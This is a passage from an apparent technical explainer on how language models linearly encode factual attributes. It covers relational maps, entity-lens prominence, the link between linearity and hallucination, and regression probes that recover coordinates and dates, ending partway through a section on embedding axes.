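The most direct test of the selector used facts the model had never been trained on. The researchers froze a trained network and drew new random facts. For each subject they calculated, without any training, the shortest vector from which the existing linear readouts would return the new answers. With these vectors, the frozen MLP reached substantial accuracy on the new facts. Its weights couldn't have contained those facts, so it must have been selecting answers from the vectors. In networks trained with fixed random vectors, the same procedure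 gave accuracy near chance. Changing a single attribute in a subject's vector also tended to change the answer for that relation but not for the others.

Real text is less tidy than random facts about one-token subjects. A one-layer model trained on about 184,000 sentences about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages recalled 99.4% of a sample of them. For held-out entities, linear maps identified the first token of the answer 71% of the time from the embeddings and 52% of the time from the layer's output vectors. For people, the figures were 85% and 57%. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the drop to the training objective, which rewards the model at the name's position for predicting the next word of the sentence rather than the attribute. Hernandez and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the collapse of their maps in GPT-J's late layers.

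### Probes on five pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same linear structure in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They had Anthropic's Claude compile a dataset of well-known entities and told it to skip any entity if it was unsure of even one attribute. The dataset includes 866 people, each with seven attributes: century, city and country of birth, gender, main language, occupation and religion.

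For every relation and layer, they trained an affine map on the subject representations of 80% of the entities and tested it on the other 20%. The map was trained to predict the row of the model's scoring matrix for the first token of the right answer. At test time they ranked all of the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary by how well each token's row matched the map's output, which is harder than choosing from a list of occupations.

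They summarize the ranks with the mean reciprocal rank, in which an answer in first place counts 1, one in second place 1/2 and one in tenth place 1/10. Three test people with those ranks would average 0.53. The table averages the results over the five models. "Before the first layer" refers to the embedding of the name's last token.

| Category | Mean reciprocal rank before the first layer | Mean reciprocal rank at the best layer | Right token ranked first at the best layer |
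|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

The score for people is high, but the probes already reach 0.44 from a surname, or a fragment of one, before the model has combined it with the rest of the name. Some attributes have one very common answer, and a surname can be a good clue to a language. The evidence for enrichment is the rise from 0.44 to 0.69, mostly in the middle layers. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which uses a different kind of linear probe, also finds that abstract properties peak in the middle layers and that surface features appear earlier.

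Averages over seven attributes also hide large differences between them. In the largest Qwen model, gender and country of birth were among the easier attributes to decode, while occupation and religion were among the harder ones.

To check that the results didn't depend on a dataset written by a language model, the researchers repeated the analysis on T-REx, which links sentences from Wikipedia to entries in the database Wikidata. They kept only facts for which the first token of the correct answer was among the model's top three predictions. In Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B respectively, the probes ranked that token first 85% and 86% of the time for the language a person speaks, 55% and 57% for citizenship, and 30% and 35% for place of birth. Across all relations, they were right about 55% of the time in both models, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

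These results fit the idea that a single vector carries many attributes in linear form, but they don't show that each probe relies on a different attribute. In the artificial task the facts were random, so a map for one relation could not succeed by using the answer to another. In the real world, most people born in Japan speak Japanese and hold Japanese citizenship, so a probe trained to predict birthplace, language or citizenship could score well by using either of the other two.

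### Applying one relation's map to another's subjects

Christ and colleagues tested how specific the maps are by applying the map for each of the 47 relations in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset to the subjects of every other relation. This gives a 47 × 47 grid of faithfulness scores. If each map captured only its own relation, the scores should be high on the diagonal and close to zero everywhere else.

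Most maps worked best on their own relation, but many of the other scores were above zero, and several exceeded 0.7. The original dataset contains few closely related relations, so Christ and colleagues built a larger one of 79 relations, with groups that share a kind of answer, such as a country, a year or a color. In GPT-J, the grid of scores for this dataset formed blocks. A map fitted to one relation also worked on others in the same block, and scores were zero between blocks without a common property. The same block structure appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

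One block contains relations whose answers are countries and whose subjects include cities, landmarks, dishes and first names. A map that takes a city to its country can thus do much the same thing as one that takes a dish to its country of origin. Both maps seem to read the same term in the sum of codes, which encodes something like "associated with Italy" whether the subject is Naples or risotto. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract properties, and that these properties are coarser than the relations the maps are named after.

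The evidence is stronger for some properties than for others. Maps for the gender that the model associates with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with scores of around 0.65. The occupation map scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic map did. But there were only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would be right at least half the time. The maps for the inside and outside colors of fruit were also interchangeable, but they scored only about 0.3.

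Some of the overlap comes from spelling. The map for a word's first letter also works on superlatives, probably because "fastest" and "fast" begin with the same token. Another group of overlapping relations can be answered by copying part of the subject, as with theorems named after mathematicians.

The sharing also has limits. The gender relations split into two blocks, where Christ and colleagues had expected one. One block contains roles and traits, and the other contains the names of authors, scientists, athletes and actors. So the map that extracts the gender associated with "nurse" doesn't work for a named person. The age relations, which include the birth years of presidents and the names of young animals, had nothing in common.

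### Compressing the maps

If several maps do the same job, the whole collection should be compressible. Each matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 47 of them have about 788 million in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a set of small arrays that together generate a matrix for any relation given as input.

The simpler of their two designs compresses the subject's vector to a short one, does the same to a vector for the relation, combines the two in a small three-dimensional array, and expands the result back to full length. All the relations share these parts. With 100 numbers for the subject, 100 for the object and eight for the relation, the network has

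4,096 × (100 + 100 + 8) + 100 × 100 × 8 = 931,968

parameters, about 850 times fewer than the separate matrices. Networks with less than a million parameters had a higher mean faithfulness than the 0.41 of the maps computed from Jacobians.

That comparison favors the networks, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the correct answers, while each Jacobian-based map used eight examples. The networks did much worse on new subjects. When Christ and colleagues held out a quarter of the subjects in the larger dataset, mean faithfulness was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common answer. The network scored higher than this baseline on 49 of the 79 relations, the same on eight and lower on 22.

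Shared properties also can't fully explain why the maps compress, because the original 47 relations overlap little in meaning and their maps still compress well. One reason is that a map needs only a few directions to separate five sports or six instruments, so most of its 16 million entries are redundant. Networks with shared parts did beat compressed maps trained separately for each relation, which suggests that the maps also share some structure, but that structure need not consist of properties a person would recognize.

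A test on unseen relations supports the property view more directly. Christ and colleagues trained a network on three-quarters of the relations and had it generate maps for the others from their relation vectors alone. This worked only when a new relation was so close to one in the training set that their maps were practically interchangeable. But for arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 11", the generated maps averaged 0.96 on operations left out of training. Sums have a regular structure that lets a network infer the missing maps, but facts about people and places apparently don't, at least at this density of examples.

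### What a "birthplace" map may be reading

A map's name describes the data researchers used to estimate it, but the map may extract something else. For example, the "name birthplace" relation, which links first names to countries, belongs to the country block, so its map may extract a general association with a country rather than a birthplace.

The same caution applies to probes for real people. Suppose 95 out of 100 people in a test set are citizens of the country they were born in. A map that recovers citizenship perfectly but contains no information about birth will score 95% on country of birth. Testing on held-out people won't reveal the problem, because the two attributes match just as often among them.

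To tell which attribute a map picks out, one can test it on people whose attributes differ. Albert Camus was a French writer born in Algeria, so a map that returns "France" for him is probably picking out nationality or language. A map meant to pick out cities can be tested on people from the same country. If it picks out only the country, it will give everyone born in France the same city, most likely Paris, and will still often be right. The T-REx scores of 30–35% for place of birth don't show whether the probes do better than that, because the baseline guesses the single most common answer regardless of a person's country. A fairer baseline would guess the most common birthplace within each country.

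## Attributes that a linear map fails to read

For some relations, no linear map that researchers have tried so far reproduces most of the facts a model states correctly. Hernandez and colleagues report that GPT-J names the right chief executive for 69 companies, although one of their tables gives about 90 of 298. None of their linear methods matched the model on more than 6% of these companies, whichever layer they read from and whichever examples they used. The results for people's parents are about as poor. GPT-J names the right father for about 206 of 991 people and the right mother for about 183 of 994, but faithfulness is only 0.07 for fathers and 0.14 for mothers.

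Faithfulness varies similarly in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, where Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% for capitals but only 7.5% for fathers and 5% for chief executives. They included subjects for whom the model's answer was wrong, so some of the failures may involve fathers the model doesn't know. Hernandez and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J got right, so missing knowledge can't explain their result.

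Using more examples to estimate the maps doesn't remove the gap between relations. Both studies estimated each map from eight examples, whereas *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* uses regression on three-quarters of the known pairs for each relation. It scores a map by how much closer the map's output is to the answer's vector than the subject's own vector is. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The gain is 0.62 for chief executives and 0.69 for fathers, compared with 0.92 for the constellations of stars and 0.94 for the countries of landmarks. A gain of 0.62 is still large, but the map may well point towards people's names in general without singling out the right person.

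The company's vector can still be used to find the chief executive, even though the linear map fails. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a method that inserts the vector into a second prompt, right after a phrase that expresses the relation, and lets the model's remaining layers produce the answer. This gave the right chief executive for 47.8% of companies, compared with 5.0% for a logistic regression probe, a standard linear classifier. For the currencies of countries, the figures were 51.0% and 17.7%.

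The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because a classifier can't choose an answer that never occurred in its training data. In Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, 298 companies have 287 different chief executives, so the right answer for a new company would rarely appear in the part used for training. The other method could succeed either because the vector encodes the chief executive in a nonlinear form or because later layers look up the name from a vector that only identifies the company.

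### Large answer sets

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that a linear map does worst on relations whose answers are the names of people or companies. They suggest that these sets of answers may be too large for a model to encode linearly at a single layer. Their dataset has 968 different fathers, 962 mothers and 287 chief executives, but only 24 capitals and five sports.

The number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation, because some attributes with few possible answers also give poor results. In GPT-J, faithfulness is 0.42 for the positions that athletes play (14 possible answers) and 0.31 for the makers of products (30). It is 0.95 for the past tenses of verbs (76), though a past tense is close to the word already in the vector.

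The theory of attribute codes also counts against this explanation. The formula in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives about 60 coordinates for a code for one of 968 fathers and about 28 for one of 24 capitals. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, far more than either code needs. Linear maps also worked in the small networks trained on random facts, where each relation had 4,096 possible answers.

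A large answer set makes the test harder. When the map's constant has already pushed the output towards the right kind of word, an output that is some way off can still be closest to "basketball" if there are only five sports. If there are hundreds of similar names, the same error will often make a wrong name the closest. Two relations that a model encodes equally linearly can therefore differ a lot in faithfulness.

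### Late layers

In GPT-J, faithfulness for sports drops sharply after about layer 17. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the vector at the name then switches to predicting the next word. This can't explain the low faithfulness for chief executives, which is low at the earlier layers too.

The collapse may also occur because attention heads have already copied the sport from the name's vector by layer 17. When other words follow the name, a change in its vector can reach the answer only through the attention heads of later layers. Once heads have copied the sport, such a change has little effect on the answer, and the Jacobian is close to zero even if the vector still encodes the sport.

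In prompts where the answer directly follows a name such as "Lionel Messi", the model answers at the last token of the name. Later layers leave less computation for the linear map to approximate, and after the last layer the map's input and output are the same vector. Faithfulness would therefore have to improve towards the last layer under either explanation, so these prompts don't help distinguish the two.

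Trained probes are more informative here because they don't depend on what later layers use. In three models tested on facts from Wikipedia, the probes in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* did best about 75% of the way through the network and only slightly worse at the final layer. This suggests that most of the attribute information stays readable, at least in those models, and that part of the collapse comes from the Jacobian method.

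### How prominent the attribute is

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a linear map works to the extent that the subject's vector already suggests the answer before the model receives any question. A country's vector may strongly suggest its capital, whereas an actor's vector may suggest films but give little indication of the actor's father. The researchers developed a readout called the entity lens to measure this without using the relation.

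To apply it to a country, they put eight other countries into the neutral prompt "{} is known for". For each of the eight, they compute the Jacobian from the country's vector at layer 17 to the final vector at the end of the prompt. They then multiply the vector s of the country they are interested in by each of these matrices and average the results:

lens(s) = mean of [Jᵢs]

The model's scoring step turns this average into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. In a separate prompt, the researchers ask the model for the country's capital and note the first token of its answer. They find this token's rank in the lens's ranking, take the base-ten logarithm, and reverse the sign. The relation's score is the median of these values over its subjects, so a median rank of 10 gives −1 and a median rank of 1,000 gives −3.

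The calculation resembles a linear relational embedding without the constant, but neither the prompt nor the eight examples mention capitals. The same lens can therefore be used for every relation that has countries as subjects.

A second version, the contrastive lens, uses the difference between the subject and each example:

contrastive lens(s) = mean of [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

The subtraction is meant to remove what the entities have in common. For Russia, it should favor "vodka" and "Kremlin" over "Europe". But it can also remove the answer when the examples share it. When Rohweder and colleagues applied the contrastive lens to 61 French speakers, the median rank of the token "French" was 47 with eight non-French people as examples and 665 with eight French people. Without the subtraction, the median rank stayed between 55 and 82 for all the sets of examples they tried, so they prefer the simpler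 version.

The contrastive score and the simpler score have rank correlations with faithfulness of 0.74 and 0.77, respectively, in OLMo-3-7B across the 28 relations in the dataset that have named subjects. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score and faithfulness put the relations in the same order. The table converts the published contrastive scores into typical ranks.

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Typical rank of the model's answer in the lens | Faithfulness |
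|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 1.3 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Country → capital | 1.0 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Athlete → sport | 63.6 | 17 | 0.95 |
| Person → native language | 30.6 | 49 | 0.92 |
| Landmark → continent | 189.4 | 270 | 0.92 |
| Person → occupation | 26.5 | 550 | 0.71 |
| Person → father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 0.07 |
| Person → mother | 1.0 | 15,000 | 0.07 |
| Company → headquarters | 4.1 | 17,000 | 0.54 |
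| Person → university | 1.3 | 24,000 | 0.59 |
| Company → chief executive | 1.0 | 32,000 | 0.05 |

The correlation persists under several controls. It is 0.76 after adjusting for either the number of subjects per answer or how common the answer's token is, and 0.78 after adjusting for both. Leaving out all the relations about one type of subject at a time, such as people, gives values between 0.70 and 0.80.

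In six other models, the contrastive lens's correlation with faithfulness ranges from 0.43 to 0.69. It is lowest in GPT-J, where applying the model's scoring step directly to the subject's vector gives a slightly higher correlation (0.47). In Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, that simpler method reaches 0.79 and the contrastive lens 0.66. The lens is also sensitive to the prompt. Its correlation in Qwen3 8B was only 0.34 until the researchers put a line break before the name, because the vector at the first position was unusually large. The evidence that prominence predicts faithfulness is therefore better than the evidence for using the contrastive lens to measure prominence.

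General enrichment seems to matter less than how prominent the specific answer is. Rohweder and colleagues also tried Geva and colleagues' measure of enrichment, which is based on words from Wikipedia paragraphs. Its correlation with faithfulness was zero or negative in all seven models.

One check on what the lens measures is how often OLMo-3-7B mentions the attribute when it writes freely about the subject after two neutral openings. It mentioned the country for 96% of cities, the sport for 69% of athletes, and the parent for only about 10% of people. Across 14 relations, this rate had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens had the correct answer in its top five. Frequency in the training data also predicts faithfulness, but less well, with a correlation of 0.46 for the number of documents that mention both subject and object and 0.57 for the number that mention the object.

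### Parents, chief executives and first names

The table contains some large exceptions. A person's father typically ranks higher in the lens than their university, yet the map for universities is far more faithful. To find such exceptions systematically, Rohweder and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts faithfulness from the lens score. Faithfulness was below the line by 38 percentage points for fathers, 30 for mothers and 26 for chief executives. It was above the line by 29 points for the gender of first names, 26 for universities and 24 for the continents of landmarks.

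Their explanation makes the size of the answer set relevant again. No name is chiefly "known for" its gender, but a map with only two possible answers can be right even when the answer isn't prominent. When nearly every subject has its own answer, faithfulness is close to zero anyway, and a somewhat better rank makes no difference. Unique answers don't always cause failure, as capitals show. The map seems to fail when the answer is one of hundreds and is also far from what is most prominent in the subject's vector.

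All of this evidence is correlational, but Rohweder and colleagues tested more directly how much of a map depends on the relation. They combined the constant from the map for capitals with the subject-dependent part of the map for largest cities. On the same 22 countries for which the constant alone produced no capitals, this combination produced 12, as many as the original capital map. The reverse combination produced eight largest cities, compared with 12 for the original largest-city map. So the constant largely determines whether the map produces capitals or largest cities, and the subject-dependent part carries information that can be used for both.

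Replacing the subject part with the output of the simpler entity lens, which involved neither relation, gave the right sport for 21 of 24 athletes, compared with 22 for the full map. But it gave the right answer for only seven capitals and four largest cities. Prominence under a neutral prompt can therefore account for nearly all of the map's correct answers on sports and about half of those on capitals.

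The model could name both cities for all 22 countries, so the ten wrong capitals are the linear map's errors. Some of the map's wrong answers are closely associated with the country. It gave "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco, "Geneva" for Switzerland, and the country's own name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam.

### Errors in the measurement

The lens is much worse at predicting which individual facts a map will recover. Within a relation, the correlation between an answer's rank in the lens and its rank in the map's output has a median of only 0.24, and for universities it is −0.40. Rohweder and colleagues trace part of this to flaws in their dataset, which most research on these maps also uses.

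A linear map could work perfectly and still return the wrong attributes, because the vector it reads may represent a different entity. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token in the lens is "whistlebl", apparently because the surname evokes a Norwegian law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens include "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" evokes machining, since CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. The surname or final abbreviation seems to dominate the vector at the last token of the name.

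Scoring only the first token also inflates the result for universities in OLMo-3-7B, since the model's answer begins with "University" for 54 of the 91 people. This helps explain why that relation lies so far above the line. Parents' names share many first tokens too, and in GPT-J's vocabulary the names of the 968 fathers begin with only 400 different tokens. This overlap should make the task easier, because the map needs to recover only the beginning of the father's name, but it still fails. However, a map that recovered the father's surname but not his first name would get no credit.

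Spelling can also decide the score. In the test on 22 countries, the model's answer "Sao Paulo" counted as a miss because it lacked the accent, and "Delhi" did because the expected answer was "New Delhi". A bare "N" counted as a hit for Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau.

Faithfulness is especially easy to overestimate for years, because OLMo-3-7B's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3". In the first run, the relations for presidents' birth years and election years both scored 1.00 because the model and the map both produced the space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores to 0.74 and 0.79. Even these scores count a match on the first three digits as correct, so a map that finds only the right decade passes. Without this correction, the correlation between lens and faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

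Finally, Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and β for each relation and reported the best one, using the same subjects to choose it and to score it. This inflates faithfulness, especially for relations with only 19 to 24 subjects, where a few lucky answers can noticeably raise the score. Because this bias only raises scores, it can't explain why the maps for parents and chief executives scored just 5–7% even at their best settings.

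### Differences between models, layers and phrasings

A poor score can also reflect the choice of model or method. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines this using the language and tense of sentences, whether they express an opinion, and whether they are true. The researchers trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's probabilities for the possible answers from the sentence's vector alone. They measured the probe's agreement with the model's top answer by the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect agreement.

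The probe scored 0.98 on the language of a sentence in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Its scores on truth were much closer, at 0.94 and 0.90. The probe could read language and tense in earlier layers than truth. In the last layers, it often matched the model's probabilities less well, even where it still picked the same top answer as the model.

The wording of the question mattered more in Gemma than in Llama. When the question about the sentence's language was asked in Italian instead of English, agreement fell by 6.7 points in Llama. In Gemma, asking it in Italian or Spanish lowered agreement by 12.5 points on average. For truth, Llama's results hardly changed when the possible answers were "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No" instead of "True" and "False", while Gemma's varied substantially, mostly in the early layers. Hernandez and colleagues found only small effects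 of wording for capitals and sports in GPT-J, so their result may not carry over to every model.

The study also compared its probe with maps from averaged Jacobians. The Jacobian maps came close to the probe for truth but failed for the other three properties, including tense, where the probe scored 0.95 in Llama. So a low score for a Jacobian map doesn't prove that the property lacks a linear encoding. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the Jacobian maps needed a different prompt and used only five examples. For three of the four properties in Llama, the best β was 5.0, the largest value the researchers tried, so a larger one might have worked better.

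A probe can also match a model's answers when those answers are inaccurate. Llama was no better at telling opinions from facts than a rule that always gives the more common label, but the probe still reproduced its answers with a score of 0.88. Gemma gave nearly the same answer to every sentence on this task, so a linear readout can match it with a constant alone, and the researchers treat that result as trivial.

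### Linear relations and invented answers

High linearity may make a model more likely to hallucinate about a subject it doesn't know. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions about 3,000 invented subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. One question asked which constellation the star "Bolo-03459" belongs to. The star doesn't exist, so any specific answer, such as "Scorpius", counts as a hallucination.

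Models hallucinated more often on more linear relations. The correlation between a relation's linearity and its hallucination rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across models. Linearity here is the gain in cosine similarity described above, measured on real subjects. An earlier version of the study, with 6,000 invented entities but only six relations, found correlations of 0.78 to 0.82.

The researchers suggest that a linear relation gives the model a general method for turning any subject into a plausible object. The two-part form of the map shows how this could work. For an invented landmark, the subject part contributes little, but the constant still pushes the output towards the names of countries, and the model answers "United States". For a relation without such a method, the model has to rely on what it has stored about the particular subject. If it has stored nothing, it is more likely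 to decline to answer.

Wrong answers about real subjects fit this account. The researchers collected 13,960 answers that differed from the one in the dataset, and a second AI model judged whether each was the right kind of thing, such as an existing company for the maker of a product. About 81% were, and the share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. For less linear relations, models more often made up a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. When models did answer questions about known subjects, they were also more accurate on the more linear relations, although they invented more answers about unknown subjects on those relations.

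The causal claim is untested. Nobody has shown that the linear map, applied to an invented subject, produces the answer the model then gives, or that disrupting the map makes the model decline. A simpler explanation is that models may hallucinate more when answers are easier to guess. A continent is easier to guess than a chief executive's name, and relations with few common answers tend to be more linear. The researchers adjusted for the spread of answers in six ways, and linearity still significantly predicted hallucination in five of them. It did not when they adjusted for the effective number of answers, which counts common answers more heavily than rare ones. With only 15 relations, the two explanations are hard to separate.

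Instructions to the model can also outweigh any effect of the relation. In the main experiment, the researchers told the models to answer with a single short phrase, which may encourage guessing. When the researchers told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, hallucination rates fell to zero or nearly zero in most of the models.

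## Reading coordinates and dates with regression probes

A linear relational embedding ranks tokens, which suits answers such as "trumpet". But latitudes and dates are quantities, and a ranking doesn't reflect that 1925 is a much better answer than 1825 when the correct year is 1926. Researchers therefore read coordinates and dates with regression probes, which output a number.

### From "Caspian Sea" to a latitude and a longitude

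*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the founding study for large models. To locate the Caspian Sea, Gurnee and Tegmark run its name through the model and save the vector at the name's last token in every layer. Each layer's probe predicts latitude with one weighted sum of the vector's entries and longitude with another. A good probe should return about 42 and 51 (42° N, 51° E). Southern latitudes and western longitudes are negative.

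To find the weights, they stack the vectors of the training places as the rows of a matrix A and the true latitudes and longitudes as the rows of a matrix Y. Ridge regression then chooses the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty λ. The solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0, this is ordinary least squares.

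To see what the penalty does, suppose a model's vectors have two coordinates. Latitude rises by about 10 degrees for each unit of the first, and the second is noise.

| Training place | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0.01 | 11 |
| B | 0 | −0.02 | 28 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 51 |

The mean latitude is 30, and the probe predicts the difference from it. Least squares gives weights of 10 and 100, which fit all three places exactly. The weight of 100 arises only because the noise happens to correlate with the small deviations from the 10-degree rule. For a new place with coordinates (1, 0.1) and a true latitude of 40, the probe predicts 30 + 10 + 10 = 50.

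The two coordinates are uncorrelated here, so ridge regression simply adds λ to the denominator of each weight. With λ = 0.1, the weights become

80 ÷ (8 + 0.1) = 9.88 and 0.06 ÷ (0.0006 + 0.1) = 0.60

and the prediction is 30 + 9.88 + 0.06 = 39.94. The penalty barely changes the weight on the coordinate that varies a lot, but it almost removes the weight on the one that hardly varies. This matters for language models, whose vectors have thousands of coordinates.

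Too large a penalty also shrinks the useful weight, which falls to 5 at λ = 8. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation. In principle, this method fits the probe to all but one of the training places, measures the error on the omitted place, and repeats this for every place and every candidate λ. For ridge regression, a shortcut gives all these errors without refitting. They don't use the test places to choose λ.

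### Six datasets of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to every layer of Meta's Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and of six smaller Pythia models. The table gives R² on held-out entities for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, at a layer 60% of the way through the network. The last column gives results for a nonlinear probe, an MLP with 256 units.

| Dataset | Entities | What the probe predicts | 7B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
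|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

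Probes with these scores can still make sizable errors. The songs, films and books date from 1950 to 2020. If they were spread evenly over those years, an R² of 0.885 would mean a typical error of about seven years. Under the same assumption, an R² of 0.746 for headlines from 2010 to 2020 would mean a typical error of about a year and a half.

To limit shortcuts, the researchers changed names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token wouldn't be the name of a state. They also kept all of an artist's or author's works together in either the training data or the test data. Other biases remain. The world places come from English Wikipedia, and the United Kingdom has far more railway stations in the data than any other country, so a probe could learn to associate stations with Britain.

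The scores rise smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off, which fits the account of enrichment in early and middle layers. They also rise with model size. The Pythia models do much worse than the Llama-2 models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because the Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens and the Llama-2 models on two trillion. New York has the lowest scores, probably because many of its schools, churches and housing projects are obscure. The largest model also has its biggest relative advantage there.

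The nonlinear probe improves R² by at most 0.02 in any of the models, and Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the encoding is linear. In several cases the nonlinear probe does worse, by almost 0.1 on headlines in the 7B model. The probe is an MLP, which can closely imitate any linear readout, so its lower scores must come from overfitting or imperfect training. Those cases are therefore weak evidence about whether the vectors contain further nonlinear information.

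Changing the prompt to ask for a place's latitude and longitude, or to specify that it is in New York, made little or no difference to the scores. This suggests that the vector encodes the attribute before the model receives a question, as do the results of Hernandez and colleagues with prompts that contained only a name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably, which surprised the researchers. Writing names in capital letters, which may make it harder for the model to assemble the name from its tokens, lowered them less. For headlines, adding a final period and reading the vector there improved the scores.

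To limit memorization, Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the largest principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The probes ranked places and dates in roughly the right order with few components, but R² rose much more slowly as the researchers added more. They conclude that the model represents space and time explicitly, and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert the model's own scale into degrees and years. The first few components mostly separated types of entity, such as books and songs, which partly explains why two or three components weren't enough.

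Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a high R² doesn't imply that the model uses the encoding, although they also found individual neurons that track places and dates.

### Proximity error

An error of 500 km is more serious on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, because the East Coast has many more places within that distance. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also use proximity error, which adjusts for local density. A place's proximity error is the share of entities whose predicted positions are closer to the place's true position than its own prediction is.

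Suppose a probe puts the Caspian Sea 600 km from its true position. If the predictions for 50 out of 1,000 places fall within 600 km of the sea's true position, the proximity error is 0.05. A perfect prediction scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

In Llama-2-70B, the average proximity error was 0.07 for world places, 0.12 for US places and 0.26 for New York. So for a typical place in New York, about a quarter of the entities had predictions closer to its true position than its own prediction was. The 7B model had the same average for world places, even though its R² was lower. The two measures can differ because R² gives the most weight to very large errors, such as putting a place on the wrong continent. Proximity error is higher when the probe's training data leave out the place's whole country.

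### Maps from newspapers and small models

Researchers had recovered rough maps from text long before large language models. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) reasoned that articles tend to mention neighboring cities in similar contexts. They counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph of text from three American newspapers, then used latent semantic analysis to compress the counts into 300 numbers per word. From these numbers, they computed the similarity of every pair among 50 large US cities. They then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones were close together.

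The resulting maps correlated with the true map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These correlations are weak, but the method used no coordinates to make the maps. It recovers only relative positions. As Gatti and colleagues (2022) note in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, such a map doesn't show which axis is latitude and which is longitude, or whether north and south are reversed. A regression probe gets its orientation and scale from thousands of true coordinates, so its higher scores partly reflect this extra information.

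The approach also works for fictional places. *Representing spatial structure through maps and language* (2012) applied it to the cities of Middle-earth, the setting of *The Lord of the Rings*. The positions it derived from word statistics predicted where people placed the cities, and the predictions were better for people who had learned about the cities from text than for people who had studied a map.

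Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, fitted probes to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using 3,527 cities and 249 countries. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km, accurate enough to identify the continent but not much more. To check that the probes weren't just memorizing, they also trained them on shuffled coordinates. For cities, the linear probes' errors were lower with real coordinates than with shuffled ones by 36% for GPT-2, 56% for the larger BERT model, and 50% for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. They concluded that the models encoded limited geographic information, though larger ones encoded more.

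Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the difference from their own results to model size, since the largest of these models had about 345 million parameters. But the studies also differ in that Liétard and colleagues averaged the last four layers, had fewer than 3,000 cities for training, and used fixed penalties instead of tuning them. Word vectors also do fairly well when there are more places to train on. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a ridge probe on the averaged word vectors of place names has an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

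### Newer models, and an axis from a few examples

One way to reduce the help a probe gets is to use almost no labels. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, did this with commercial embedding models, which return one vector for a whole text. They choose a few pairs of texts or places from opposite ends of a scale, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and add up the differences:

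axis = (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + …

A new item's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and this axis. The method involves no fitting, so it can't learn the shape of the continents from thousands of examples.

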